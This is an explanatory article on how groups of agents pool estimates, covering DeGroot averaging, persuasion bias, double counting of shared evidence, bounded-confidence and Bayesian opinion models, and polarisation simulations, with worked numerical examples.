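In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identify a "weak learning" condition that covers exchanges like this one. It requires that whenever some rule using both people's evidence predicts better than a constant, some rule using only one person's evidence does too, even if only slightly. They show that this condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition. Linear rules with bounded weights satisfy it, so if a weighted sum of all the evidence can still improve on the current estimate, at least one person can find an improvement using their own evidence.

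They use this to derive a guarantee for Bayesians with any common prior. If the quantity has a limited range, then after a long enough conversation the estimates are, on average, at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses everything both people know, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. The estimates can still be much less accurate than the pooled estimate. For example, if each person sees one of two random bits and the answer is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, the best linear rule always predicts 1/2, and so do both people.

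Collina and colleagues also show how two parties can match the best linear rule without a common prior or Bayesian calculations. Each day, the parties exchange predictions about a new case and then learn the outcome. Each must keep track of its mistakes so that, for example, on the days when Bob said 0.6 and Alice answered 0.7, no linear rule using only Alice's evidence would have done better than her 0.7. Efficient learning methods can meet this requirement over time, and the average error of the final predictions then approaches that of the best linear rule that uses both parties' evidence.

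If reports travel in only one direction, the order of the agents matters. If Finn speaks first and Eve can't reply, she learns nothing from his "100", and her estimate still has half of the original variance. If Eve then passes her estimate to a third person who also knows the scale's error, that person can work out the weight. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* studies long chains in which each agent trains a linear model on its own data and the previous agent's prediction. If every group of M consecutive agents has all the relevant data between them, then after D agents the extra error, compared with the best linear model, is at most proportional to M/√D, so the chain must be four times as long to halve this limit.

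Adding more agents without making the chains longer may not help. The same paper gives examples in which a perfect linear rule exists, but if no chain has more than D links, no agent who sees one variable can reduce the squared error below 1/(D + 1) of its original value. When many agents all report directly to one central agent, D is 1, so half of the original error can remain however many agents there are.

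## What happens when agents average repeatedly and ignore shared sources?

In the three-agent line, A could reach the pooled estimate of 4 because it knew that B's second report already contained A's own measurement. Agents who don't know who talks to whom can't make that correction. They might instead average the estimates they hear each round. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied this procedure in 1974.

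### DeGroot's rule

Under DeGroot's rule, each agent replaces its estimate in every round by a weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours':

new estimate = w₁ × estimate₁ + w₂ × estimate₂ + …

The weights can't be negative and they add up to one. Each agent uses the same weights in every round, however far apart the estimates are.

Suppose each agent in the line gives equal weight to itself and to each neighbour. A and C then average two numbers, and B averages three:

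| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After one round | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 2.75 | 3.83 | 5 |
| After three rounds | 3.29 | 3.86 | 4.42 |
| After four rounds | 3.58 | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| In the long run | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.86 |

The first round gives the same estimates as ideal Bayesian updating, and B already holds the pooled estimate. The error starts in the second round, when A averages its 1.5 with B's 4, although the 4 already includes every measurement used in the 1.5. C's measurement gets a weight of 1/6 in A's new estimate instead of 1/3. B then hears A's and C's estimates, which both include B's own 3, and moves away from the pooled estimate.

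Agents who follow the rule reach consensus from any starting estimates if everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own estimate. Without the second condition, two agents who start at 0 and 3 and each adopt the other's estimate would swap estimates forever. The first condition is stricter than necessary. If one agent ignores everybody and all the others listen to that agent, directly or indirectly, they all end up at its estimate. Two agents who ignore everybody and hold different estimates would prevent consensus, as would a rule that makes agents keep returning to their initial opinions.

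The long-run estimate is a weighted average of the initial ones, and these long-run weights are the agents' influences. To find them, look for a weighted average of the group's estimates that stays the same from one round to the next. This requires each agent's influence to equal the total weight that agents give it, with each agent's contribution multiplied by that agent's own influence. In the line, A gets a weight of 1/2 from itself and 1/3 from B:

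influence of A = 1/2 × influence of A + 1/3 × influence of B

A and C therefore each have two-thirds of B's influence. Since the three influences add up to one, they are 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. The consensus is (2 × 0 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 9) ÷ 7, or about 3.86. Using the estimates after one round, 1.5, 4 and 6, gives the same result.

When neighbours all listen to each other and give equal weight to their own estimate and each neighbour's, an agent's influence on the consensus is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. B has more influence only because it is in the middle of the line. This makes the error variance of the consensus only 4% higher than that of the pooled estimate.

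### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to allow for repeated information. People with this bias give more weight to an argument they have heard five times than to one they have heard once, even if all five versions go back to the same person. Someone's influence on the group therefore depends on their connections as well as their accuracy.

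DeMarzo and colleagues show that the bias also makes people's opinions on many issues converge to a single "left-right" spectrum. This can happen in the line, where the gap between A and C halves every round while B's distance from the consensus soon shrinks much faster. Suppose the three also discuss a second question, on which A starts at 6, B at 0 and C at 3. B starts lowest, but after two rounds the estimates are 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so B is between the other two, as it is on the first question. Because the same people average with the same weights on every issue, the last visible disagreement will almost always have A on one side, C on the other and B near the middle.

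*Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) tested persuasion bias in an experiment and found that people gained influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. DeGroot's rule with equal weights doesn't predict an advantage from listening as such. Another experiment fitted the original theory better, so whether listening itself adds influence remains unsettled.

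DeGroot's rule can arise from correct Bayesian reasoning. Rahimian and Jadbabaie model agents who work out the right response to their neighbours' first reports and then apply the same rule to all later reports. If measurements are normally distributed and the agents have no useful prior information, this amounts to repeated linear averaging. Rahimian and Jadbabaie find that such averaging makes full use of the evidence only under narrow conditions. When the measurements are equally good, all agents must listen to the same number of others and have the same number of listeners.

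### When large crowds get it right

Few real networks give everyone equal weight, but a large crowd can still get close to the truth. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson consider people who start with independent, noisy signals and average repeatedly. They prove that everyone's estimate approaches the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

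A star network fails this test. With 100 agents who weight everyone they hear equally, the central agent has 34% of the influence and each outer agent has 0.7%. The error variance of the consensus is almost 12 times that of the pooled estimate, so the consensus of 100 agents is about as accurate as pooling eight or nine measurements. Adding agents barely helps, because the central agent's influence never falls below a third.

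Small groups can also have too much influence. Suppose everyone in a society, however large, gives a tenth of their weight to the same five commentators. Together, the five then have at least a tenth of the influence, so at least one of them has 2% or more. If the commentators give half of their own weight to one another, their combined influence rises to a sixth. Golub and Jackson identify such prominent groups as an obstacle to learning.

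They also find that whether people converge to the truth does not depend on how fast they approach consensus. In the star, disagreement roughly halves in every round. If the same 100 agents sit in a ring and each listens to the two beside it, they all have equal influence and their consensus is the pooled estimate, but the most persistent disagreements take more than 500 rounds to halve. A group may agree quickly because everyone listened to the same person.

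Asking people separately avoids the problem. Rahimian and Jadbabaie mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to collect each person's judgement privately rather than through public discussion. An organiser who did this with the star could give all 100 measurements equal weight.

### Counting the same evidence again

Agents can also report how certain they are and update these figures as they go. Suppose the agents in the line take precision-weighted averages, but treat every report as independent of what they already know. Each measurement has a variance of 1 and so a precision of 1. In every round, an agent adds its neighbours' precisions to its own:

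| | A | B | C | Precision of A and C | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| After two rounds | 3 | 3.86 | 4.8 | 5 | 7 |
| After three rounds | 3.5 | 3.88 | 4.25 | 12 | 17 |
| After four rounds | 3.72 | 3.88 | 4.03 | 29 | 41 |
| After five rounds | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 70 | 99 |

There are only three measurements, so nobody's precision should exceed 3. B legitimately reaches 3 after one round. Every later increase in its precision is double counting, because its neighbours' new reports repeat evidence B has already used, including its own. The stated precisions grow without limit, by a factor of about 2.4 per round.

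The estimate loses very little accuracy. The influences settle at 29%, 41% and 29%, and the consensus is about 3.88, slightly closer to 4 than under fixed weights. But after five rounds, B believes its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true figure is nearly 0.6.

False certainty makes an agent respond too little to new evidence. If B took another measurement and read 8, it should move its estimate from 3.88 to about 4.9. If it assigned its current estimate a precision of 99, it would give the new reading a weight of 1% and move only to 3.92.

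The same thing happens to probabilities for yes-or-no claims. Suppose two people start from even odds and gather separate evidence, which leaves one with odds of 3 in favour of a claim and the other with odds of 1/2. Multiplying these gives odds of 1.5, which is the correct probability of 60%. If they keep multiplying their new odds together, the odds rise to 2.25, then 5.1, then 26, and by the fifth round both people are more than 99.8% sure. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that agents who multiply beliefs in this way eventually reject every alternative except the best-supported ones, however little evidence they started with.

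### Assuming that nothing is known about the overlap

An agent can avoid this runaway certainty by more cautiously assuming that the reports may overlap to an unknown extent. *Leveraging uncertainty in collective opinion dynamics with heterogeneity* (Mengers, Raoufi and colleagues, 2024) compares this rule with the independence rule. Computing the actual overlap would be too hard.

The cautious rule is based on covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of precisions and doesn't add them up. Mengers and colleagues weight each precision by its own size, so the more certain agents count for more:

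new precision = (p₁² + p₂² + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The new variance is one divided by this. It can never be smaller than the smallest variance among the agents involved. (The preprint prints the agent's own variance in several places where its reciprocal belongs, which would mean adding a variance to precisions. The published version has the correct formulas.)

The rule keeps the ordinary precision-weighted average as the estimate. Ana, with a variance of 100, and Ben, with a variance of 400, would still move to 106 kg, but with a variance of about 118 instead of 80. That variance is large enough if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.59. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the true variance would be 144. Strict covariance intersection with the same weights would also change the estimate, to about 102 kg, and a variance of 118 would then be safe at any correlation.

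In the line, all three agents start with a precision of 1, and the cautious rule leaves it there. Equal precisions mean equal weights, so the estimates are exactly those of DeGroot's rule:

| Rule | Consensus | Precision B states after five rounds | True precision of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 3.86 | None | 2.9 |
| Precision weights, assuming independence | 3.88 | 99 | 2.9 |
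| Precision weights, assuming unknown dependence | 3.86 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Pooled estimate | 4 | 3 | 3 |

### How the rules compare in simulations

Mengers and colleagues tested these rules on simulated groups of 100 agents who exchanged estimates for ten rounds, running each setting 100 times. The networks ranged from a star to much less centralised ones with about the same average number of neighbours per agent. The agents' initial errors had standard deviations around 5. In some groups all agents were equally well informed, while in the most varied groups the standard deviations ranged from 2.5 to 7.5.

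The error has two parts, the spread of the estimates around the group's average and the bias, which here means the squared distance between that average and the truth. Every run lasted ten rounds, so a smaller final spread meant the group was approaching consensus faster.

Both precision rules did about as well as well-chosen fixed weights when agents had similar information and connections, and better when agents differed more. With fixed weights, the group gained nothing from having well-informed agents, because nobody could tell who they were. The independence rule was the fastest because confident agents moved their neighbours' estimates towards their own, and those neighbours then became confident enough to influence others.

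In another simulation, Mengers and colleagues gave every agent six neighbours but made one agent much more certain than the other 25. That agent had the most weight at first. Its neighbours soon became nearly as certain, and the greatest weight then moved outwards to the agents on the border between the certain and the uncertain.

In the star, the independence rule first helps the central agent and then harms it. After one round, the central agent has heard all 100 measurements and holds the pooled estimate, with a correct precision of 100. In the second round, it hears 99 reports, each half based on its own measurement. It treats them all as new, so the weight of its own measurement rises from 1% to 34%.

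But that swing is temporary. In the long run, the centre's influence is about 9% under this rule, compared with 34% under fixed equal weights. The outer agents rely most on the centre after it has heard from everyone, so their own measurements gain influence by passing through it. The error variance of the consensus is 1.7 times that of the pooled estimate, compared with almost 12 times under fixed equal weights. In the simulations, too, the centre of a star pulled the group towards its own opinion much more under fixed weights.

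The independence rule had a higher bias than the others when agents were similar, possibly because people in closely connected groups repeat the same evidence to one another most often. For example, suppose ten people all talk to each other, and one of them also talks to the first person in a chain of ten more. If everyone starts with an equally good measurement, each group should have half the influence. The close-knit group gets 78% under fixed equal weights. It gets 99% under the independence rule, because its members' stated certainty grows much faster than that of anyone in the chain. The error variance under the independence rule is about twice that of the pooled estimate, compared with 1.3 times under fixed weights.

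The cautious rule gave low bias across networks, and both its bias and its speed improved when some agents were better informed. Mengers and colleagues conclude that assuming independence makes better use of differences between agents, while assuming unknown dependence keeps bias low. Their comparison scores only the estimates, so it doesn't penalise the independence rule for false certainty.

### Overconfident agents at the centre

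Both precision rules rely on agents to state their initial certainty correctly. When Mengers and colleagues gave agents the wrong certainties at random, the groups usually did almost as well as before, and underconfidence did little harm. The exception was groups whose members were overconfident on average and differed widely in how confident they were.

The errors became much larger when the best-connected agents were the overconfident ones, especially in centralised networks. In the star of 100 agents, suppose everyone has an equally good measurement but one agent claims ten times its real precision. Under the independence rule, the long-run influences are:

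| Position of the agent | Influence if honest | Influence if it claims ten times its precision |
|---|---|---|
| Outer agent | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| Centre | 9% | 50% |

When the centre is overconfident, the error variance is about 25 times that of the pooled estimate, so the group is little better informed than four people would be.

The cautious rule was more vulnerable to overconfident agents than the independence rule in these settings. It guards only against overlap between reports and, like the independence rule, treats the stated precisions as accurate. Under the independence rule, however, well-informed neighbours can build up enough certainty to compete with an overconfident agent.

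In the most extreme case simulated, the agent at the centre of a star believed its standard deviation was about a hundredth of everyone else's. Ordinary overconfidence would do less damage, but the calculation for the star suggests that overstating one's precision tenfold, which means understating one's standard deviation by a factor of about three, is already serious.

### Estimates without their precision

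When Ben didn't state his precision, Ana made her estimate worse by moving to the midpoint. The problem is harder for someone who meets many people. If Gita's estimate is the average of 99 independent measurements and she meets Hugo, who has made only one, she should give his number a weight of 1%.

No fixed weight suits every stranger Gita might meet. Always giving strangers a weight of 1% could protect her, but if the next stranger also had 99 measurements, she would learn almost nothing from an estimate that deserves half the weight.

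Akbarpour, Saberi and Shameli (2017), in *Information aggregation in overlapping generations and the emergence of experts*, model a society where people meet over time and share estimates of an unknown state. In one version, they also share the sources or precisions of their estimates. In the other, they share only the estimates, and average them with weights that can depend on whom they meet and in what order. Even with these flexible weights, linear averaging doesn't lead the society, or even a fraction of its members, to the truth. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, add that different agents' beliefs don't converge in this model.

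This seems to conflict with Golub and Jackson's result, in which large crowds find the truth without sharing how precise their estimates are. But their crowd keeps averaging the same initial signals on the same network. In a society with overlapping generations, newcomers keep arriving with little information, and experienced people who can't tell who is new keep mixing fresh errors into their estimates.

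### Mistaking opinions for evidence

Agents can also mistake one another's opinions for direct observations. Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn (2022), in *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models*, study agents who answer at random in proportion to their beliefs, as people do in many psychology experiments. In one of their models, two agents each see one flip of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent draws a possible bias from its posterior, simulates a flip of a coin with that bias, and says the result, "heads" or "tails".

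If both flips land heads, each agent's estimate is 2/3, so each says "heads" two-thirds of the time at first. The pooled estimate is 3/4. Agents who understand how the answers are generated will reach the pooled estimate, because each can eventually infer what the other believes from the proportion of "heads" answers. Deshpande and colleagues prove this for any connected network.

Suppose each agent mistakes the other's answers for new flips of the real coin. After 1,000 rounds, each believes it has seen 1,001 flips, although together they have seen only two. Their estimates converge, and both become certain of the same value. But that value is random, and it equals the pooled estimate with probability zero.

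The process works like drawing balls from two urns. When both flips land heads, each urn starts with two red balls and one blue. In each round, someone draws a ball from each urn, puts it back, and adds a ball of the same colour to the other urn. The first few draws matter most, since one extra ball changes the proportions a lot when an urn holds only three. A run of early reds makes later reds more likely in both urns, and as the urns fill up, the proportion of red settles at a value that depends on chance.

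If many pairs of agents started from two heads, the values they settled on would average 2/3, below the pooled estimate of 3/4, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Each pair would be sure of a different number. After 1,000 rounds, a typical agent would put the standard deviation of its own estimate at only about 0.015.

Deshpande and colleagues offer this as a simplified picture of language models that learn from text without knowing that other language models wrote it. Real models don't update on each other's answers this neatly, so the result serves as a warning about the mistake but can't be used to predict its size.

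### Showing the sources

Better reasoning doesn't always solve the problem of shared sources. Suppose one person measures a quantity and tells 100 others the result. Each of the 100 then makes an equally good measurement and reports the average of the two. A newcomer hears these 100 reports, but not the original one. Every report contains half of the first person's error, so averaging the reports doesn't remove it. Even if the newcomer knows exactly how the reports were made, together they are worth only about four independent measurements, although they draw on 101.

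Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, study rational agents who receive normally distributed signals and act one after another. They find that learning is very inefficient in some networks where agents arrive in generations and observe the generation before them.

The loss would disappear if the newcomer in the example also heard the first person's measurement, because the newcomer could then double each of the 100 reports and subtract that measurement to recover everyone's own reading. As a more general solution, *Tell Me Why* (2025) proposes that agents report their reasons along with their beliefs. Later agents can then identify and disregard evidence they already have. In the paper's model, agents who arrive one by one learn faster and end up knowing more when their predecessors give reasons. Writing out reasons takes time and effort, so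 the paper also proposes a way to reward people for doing it.

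## When does distrust of distant opinions stop a group from converging?

Under DeGroot's rule, an agent moves a fixed share of the way towards a neighbour's estimate, so it moves further when the estimate is more distant. Precision-weighted averaging works the same way, and both rules make well-connected groups converge. But people often give an opinion less weight the further it is from their own. If all members of a group do this, the group can split into camps that no longer influence one another.

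André Martins derives distrust of distant opinions from Bayes' theorem in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*. Agents in his model consider it possible that a speaker knows nothing about the question, and they think this more likely when the speaker's estimate is far from their own.

### A speaker who may be guessing

In Martins's model, agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1. Randomly chosen pairs tell each other their estimates but not how certain they are. The listener's estimate is x, the speaker's is y, and the distance between them is d. The listener's distribution is normal with standard deviation s, and the listener assumes that an informed speaker is equally precise.

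Before hearing the report, the listener gives a probability of p to the speaker being informed. An informed speaker's report follows a normal curve around the true value. An uninformed speaker picks a number at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The right response depends on which kind of speaker it is:

- If the speaker is informed, the listener has two equally precise estimates and should move to their midpoint, (x + y)/2, with a variance of s²/2.
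- If the speaker is guessing, the listener should stay at x, with a variance of s².

The report itself helps to tell these apart. The gap between two informed estimates has a variance of 2s², so the probability density of hearing y from an informed speaker is

g = exp(−d²/4s²) ÷ (2s√π)

For a guesser, the density is 1 whatever the report. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the speaker is informed becomes

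q = p × g ÷ (p × g + 1 − p)

The listener then averages the two possible estimates, using q as the weight:

new estimate = q(x + y)/2 + (1 − q)x

The new variance is the average of the two possible variances, plus a term for the listener's doubt about which of the two estimates is right:

new variance = s²(1 − q/2) + q(1 − q)((x − y)/2)²

If s is 0.1 and p is 0.7, the results are:

| Distance between the estimates | Probability that the speaker is informed (q) | How far the listener moves | New standard deviation |
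|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.061 | 0.116 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

A speaker influences a listener most when their opinions are about 0.23 apart. When they are 0.5 apart, the listener hardly moves, although simple averaging would have moved it by 0.25. A nearby report makes the listener more certain, but a distant one makes it slightly less certain, because the listener can't quite rule out that the speaker is right.

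Martins's paper gives a different formula for g, exp(−d²/2s²) divided by s√(2π), which would be the density of the gap if the listener's own estimate had no error. This formula makes little difference at a distance of 0.1, where q becomes 0.85, but at 0.5 it reduces q from 0.013 to 0.00003. As long as s never changes, the discrepancy only affects the scale, because the published formula gives exactly the same q as the derived one does with a standard deviation about 30% smaller.

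### How many camps survive

If listeners never doubted a guess, q would always be 1. Each pair would move to the midpoint of their two guesses, and the whole group would converge. Martins points out that limiting who talks to whom wouldn't prevent this, since no lasting boundaries would form between neighbours.

When agents allow for the possibility that others are guessing, whether they converge depends on how certain they are of their own opinions. Martins simulated groups of 10,000 agents who each assumed a 0.7 probability that another agent's opinion was informed rather than a guess. Each agent's uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, stayed constant. Every group with a standard deviation of at least 0.1 reached consensus. Below 0.1, the number of surviving opinions rose quickly as the standard deviation approached zero, and a group with a standard deviation of 0.02 settled into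 seven opinions.

The agents' initial trust mattered much less. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.99 multiplies the odds that a speaker is informed by about 42, but it made only minor differences because the normal curve falls so steeply. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the distance at which q drops to a half increases only from 0.075 to 0.108 under the derived formula.

The camps never completely stop attracting each other, because q never reaches zero. But under the published formula with a standard deviation of 0.02, two agents whose opinions were a seventh of the scale apart would each move by less than a ten-billionth of the scale when they met.

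### Bounded confidence

Older models have a sharp limit instead of this gradual decline. Under bounded confidence, agents average only with those whose opinions lie within a fixed threshold of their own. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, two randomly chosen agents meet at a time. If their opinions are close enough, both move towards each other, in the simplest case to the midpoint. Deffuant and colleagues found that a high threshold leads to one average opinion and a low threshold to several clusters. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, all agents update at once, each moving to the average of its own opinion and all others within the threshold.

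Suppose three agents start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and listen to anyone less than 0.45 away. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the middle agent hears both others, and after one round the opinions are 0.3, 0.47 and 0.6. All three are now within range of one another, so they all move to 0.46 in the next round. With a threshold of 0.3, the first two agents would meet at 0.3 and the third would stay at 0.8 permanently.

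If the same agents meet in random pairs, chance can determine whether all three converge. With a threshold of 0.45, if the middle agent, at 0.4, first meets the one at 0.2, both move to 0.3, which is too far from the third agent's 0.8 for any further averaging. If the middle agent first meets the one at 0.8 instead, both move to 0.6. The agent at 0.2 is still within range, and further meetings bring all three to about 0.47. This would also be the pooled estimate if the original opinions were equally good independent measurements.

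Martins shows that bounded confidence approximates his model with constant uncertainty. Replacing q with 1 up to a certain distance and 0 beyond it gives the rule in which two agents both move to the midpoint of their estimates. This offers a reason for the threshold, which the older models assume. Agents who are less certain of their own estimate should tolerate larger disagreements.

In some later models, the threshold changes with experience. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, give each pair of agents its own threshold, which rises whenever the two compromise and falls whenever they don't. For example, a threshold of 0.45 might rise to 0.505 after a compromise or fall to 0.405 without one. Across many networks and settings, groups ended up with fewer major opinion clusters than under fixed thresholds, but took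 longer to settle. Some neighbours even reached the same opinion while remaining unreceptive to each other, presumably because other agents had brought them together.

### Uncertainty that shrinks

In another set of simulations, Martins let agents update their uncertainty as well as their estimates. Most opinions then gathered near the centre of the scale, but they never became identical. In one run, the final opinions had a mean of 0.498 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The lowest was 0.263, more than 32 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest was 0.599. The central cluster consisted of many slightly different opinions that had almost stopped changing.

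Agents stop changing their estimates because agreement makes them more certain, and greater certainty makes them more suspicious of distant opinions. A conversation with a like-minded agent can cut the variance of an agent's estimate by up to half. If ten conversations each halved it, a standard deviation of 0.1 would fall to about 0.003, and the distance beyond which the agent doubts a speaker more than trusts them would fall from 0.27 to 0.015. An agent who meets several like-minded others early on can therefore become too certain to join the majority, which may explain the outliers.

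In a longer run, 20,000 agents had 10 million conversations, and their average standard deviation fell from 0.1 to 0.000016. This certainty was unwarranted. Even if the agents had started with 20,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, pooling them would have left a standard deviation of about 0.0007, more than 40 times larger. The agents double count evidence and assume that every speaker is as precise as they have become.

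How close the group gets to consensus depends on how uncertain the agents are at the start. Very certain agents hardly change their opinions, which stay spread across the whole scale. Greater initial uncertainty brings the final opinions closer together, but Martins found that the spread never seems to disappear completely. Group size made almost no difference, with 200 agents giving practically the same results as many thousands.

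### Learning whom to trust

Martins's agents start each conversation with the same level of trust, even if they have met the speaker before. In *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, Martins (2008) instead has the listener keep the updated probability that this speaker is informed and use it the next time they meet.

With a standard deviation of 0.06, hearing an estimate identical to the listener's own multiplies the odds that the speaker is informed by a factor of 4.7. Reports up to 0.15 away increase trust, while more distant ones reduce it. A single report 0.3 away would lower trust from 0.7 to about 0.02.

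When 40 agents with this standard deviation interacted, they split into two camps. Agents ended up fully trusting everyone in their own camp and completely distrusting everyone in the other. But their opinions were much the same as in simulations where agents didn't learn whom to trust. The distance between opinions was already enough to stop distant agents from influencing each other, and the loss of trust followed the same division.

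### Sources that might be reliably wrong

The least useful speaker in Martins's model is a guesser, whom listeners can safely ignore. Distrust has a stronger effect when agents think a speaker may be wrong more often than right, because a claim from such a speaker is evidence for the opposite. Laputa, a simulation program by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, allows for this. Its agents consider whether a claim is true, and tell each other only "true" or "false". An agent with probability c for the claim, who expects a source to be right with probability t, responds to "true" by moving to

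t × c ÷ (t × c + (1 − t)(1 − c))

If t, the agent's trust in a source, is below a half, the source's message lowers the agent's probability for the claim it asserts. The agent also raises t when the source confirms the agent's existing belief and lowers t when the source contradicts it.

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) describes Mary and John, who hear the same source repeatedly say that a claim is true. Mary starts out 75% confident in the claim and John 25%. Both think the source is probably no better than a coin toss, but might be somewhat reliable or somewhat misleading. The first message leaves their opinions of the claim unchanged, but Mary's trust in the source rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and John's falls to 0.49. The second message therefore moves Mary up to 75.7% and John down to 24.3%. After 20 rounds, they are almost certain of opposite answers.

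If both had ruled out sources that are wrong more than half the time, hearing "true" could never have lowered John's probability, though he might still have ignored the source.

In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2021) used Laputa to simulate groups of 50 agents over 30 rounds. Agents could talk to one another and make their own inquiries, which gave the right answer about 60% of the time. The simulations covered 285 combinations of the agents' starting opinions and their trust in themselves and others.

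Every group polarised to some degree, and most polarised as much as possible, with half of the agents certain that the claim was true and half that it was false. The claim was always true, so the second half were wrong even though inquiries favoured the truth. Groups that leaned towards the truth from the start had a larger camp that believed it.

To find the cause, Pallavicini and colleagues then stopped agents from revising their trust. The agents still polarised, although it took longer. These checks involved far fewer runs than the main study. Agents also still polarised when they had to make a new inquiry before they could repeat themselves. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a rational person's tendency to also doubt their own ability to inquire when equally capable people disagree with them.

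Olsson doubts that this would help, because he had earlier found polarisation in groups whose members made no inquiries at all. He thinks groups polarise because agents judge sources by whether they say what the agents expect, and because agents allow for sources that are reliably wrong. This also explains why fixed trust doesn't prevent polarisation, since agents who start out trusting different people will respond to the same message in opposite ways.

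He also argues that polarisation can be rational for a group, because its average probability for the truth can rise as its members move apart. In one of his examples, John starts at 10% and Mary at 75%, and they end near 0% and 100%, so their average rises from 42.5% to 50%. Average probability is a weak standard, because two people who both said 50% would score the same. John and Mary's average squared error gets worse, rising from 0.44 to 0.50.

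Assaad and Hahn (2024) object in *Rational Polarization* that Laputa's agents count evidence twice. As agents come to trust only those who agree with them, they form isolated communities whose members keep confirming one another's views and quickly become certain. The test in which agents could not simply repeat themselves doesn't rule out such double counting, because a listener could still hear the same evidence from several speakers and treat those speakers as independent.

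Assaad and Hahn simulated 50 agents who passed on labelled pieces of evidence, recognised any they already had, and didn't judge one another's reliability. When agents eventually shared everything they knew, they reached the pooled estimate in every run. They could still polarise in sparse networks if they passed on only the strongest evidence for their current view. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of double counting, since these agents also didn't distrust one another, but it shows that agents who exchange evidence need not split into camps.

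Camps also form when agents discuss many questions at once. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), each agent has opinions on a range of issues and a separate level of trust in every other agent. An agent surprised by a message mainly revises either its opinion or its trust in the speaker, whichever it is less sure of. Groups of 100 agents started with random opinions but usually split into two camps that opposed and distrusted each other. The update rule is close to optimal for one learner with one unreliable teacher, but it leads to polarisation when a whole population uses it.

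### When agents share real evidence

New evidence can bring divided groups together. In a later version of Hegselmann and Krause's model, all agents eventually reach the truth if each is pulled even slightly towards it. But this result assumes that the evidence affects everyone directly. Agents who rely on others for their evidence may discount it when it comes from someone they disagree with.

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall model researchers who distrust distant opinions. For example, the researchers might compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though at first they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better and honestly shares the results.

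In the model from *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a researcher fully accepts results from someone with identical beliefs. The researcher's confidence in another's results falls linearly as the distance between their beliefs grows, at a rate that represents how mistrustful the community is. In some versions, researchers ignore results from anyone whose beliefs are beyond a certain distance from their own.

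Researchers who doubt the new treatment stop using it, so they produce no new evidence about it. Only results from its supporters could change the doubters' minds. But as the supporters see more successes and become more confident, their beliefs move further from those of the doubters, who then discount the supporters' results even more. The community can split permanently, with one side wrong, even though nobody has misreported anything and everyone wants the better treatment.

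O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Each side has access to the other's studies, but one side regards its opponents as quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall think such discounting is justifiable because scientists can't avoid judging how reliable other scientists are, but they don't claim it is fully rational. The community ends up with less accurate beliefs, even though each researcher could defend the habit.

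### What Martins's agents forget

In Martins's model, an agent who hears an opinion and applies Bayes' theorem gets a mixture of two normal curves, one for the case where the speaker is informed and one for the case where the speaker is guessing. The agent keeps only the mean, or the mean and variance, and starts the next conversation with a single normal curve. It forgets which reports it dismissed, so it can't notice when they support one another.

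Suppose an agent's estimate is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it initially gives each speaker a 70% chance of being informed. Twelve speakers, one after another, independently report 0.6. Martins's agent dismisses each as a guesser and moves by less than 0.00001 in total. An agent that remembered all twelve reports would realise that guessers are very unlikely to keep choosing the same number. It would be more than 99% sure that at least some of the speakers were informed, and would move to about 0.56.

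An agent who suspects each speaker with a distant opinion of guessing can still eventually give weight to a group of them who agree. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had copied one another.

*Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (Chen, Farokhi and colleagues, 2025) lets agents remember more by representing each agent's belief as a mixture of several normal curves. An agent can then think that a news outlet is probably left-leaning but may be right-leaning, without settling on a position in between. The agents use Bayes' theorem to learn from news articles but mix their beliefs with one another's by a simpler rule, so this model doesn't show how a full Bayesian would respond to distant opinions either.

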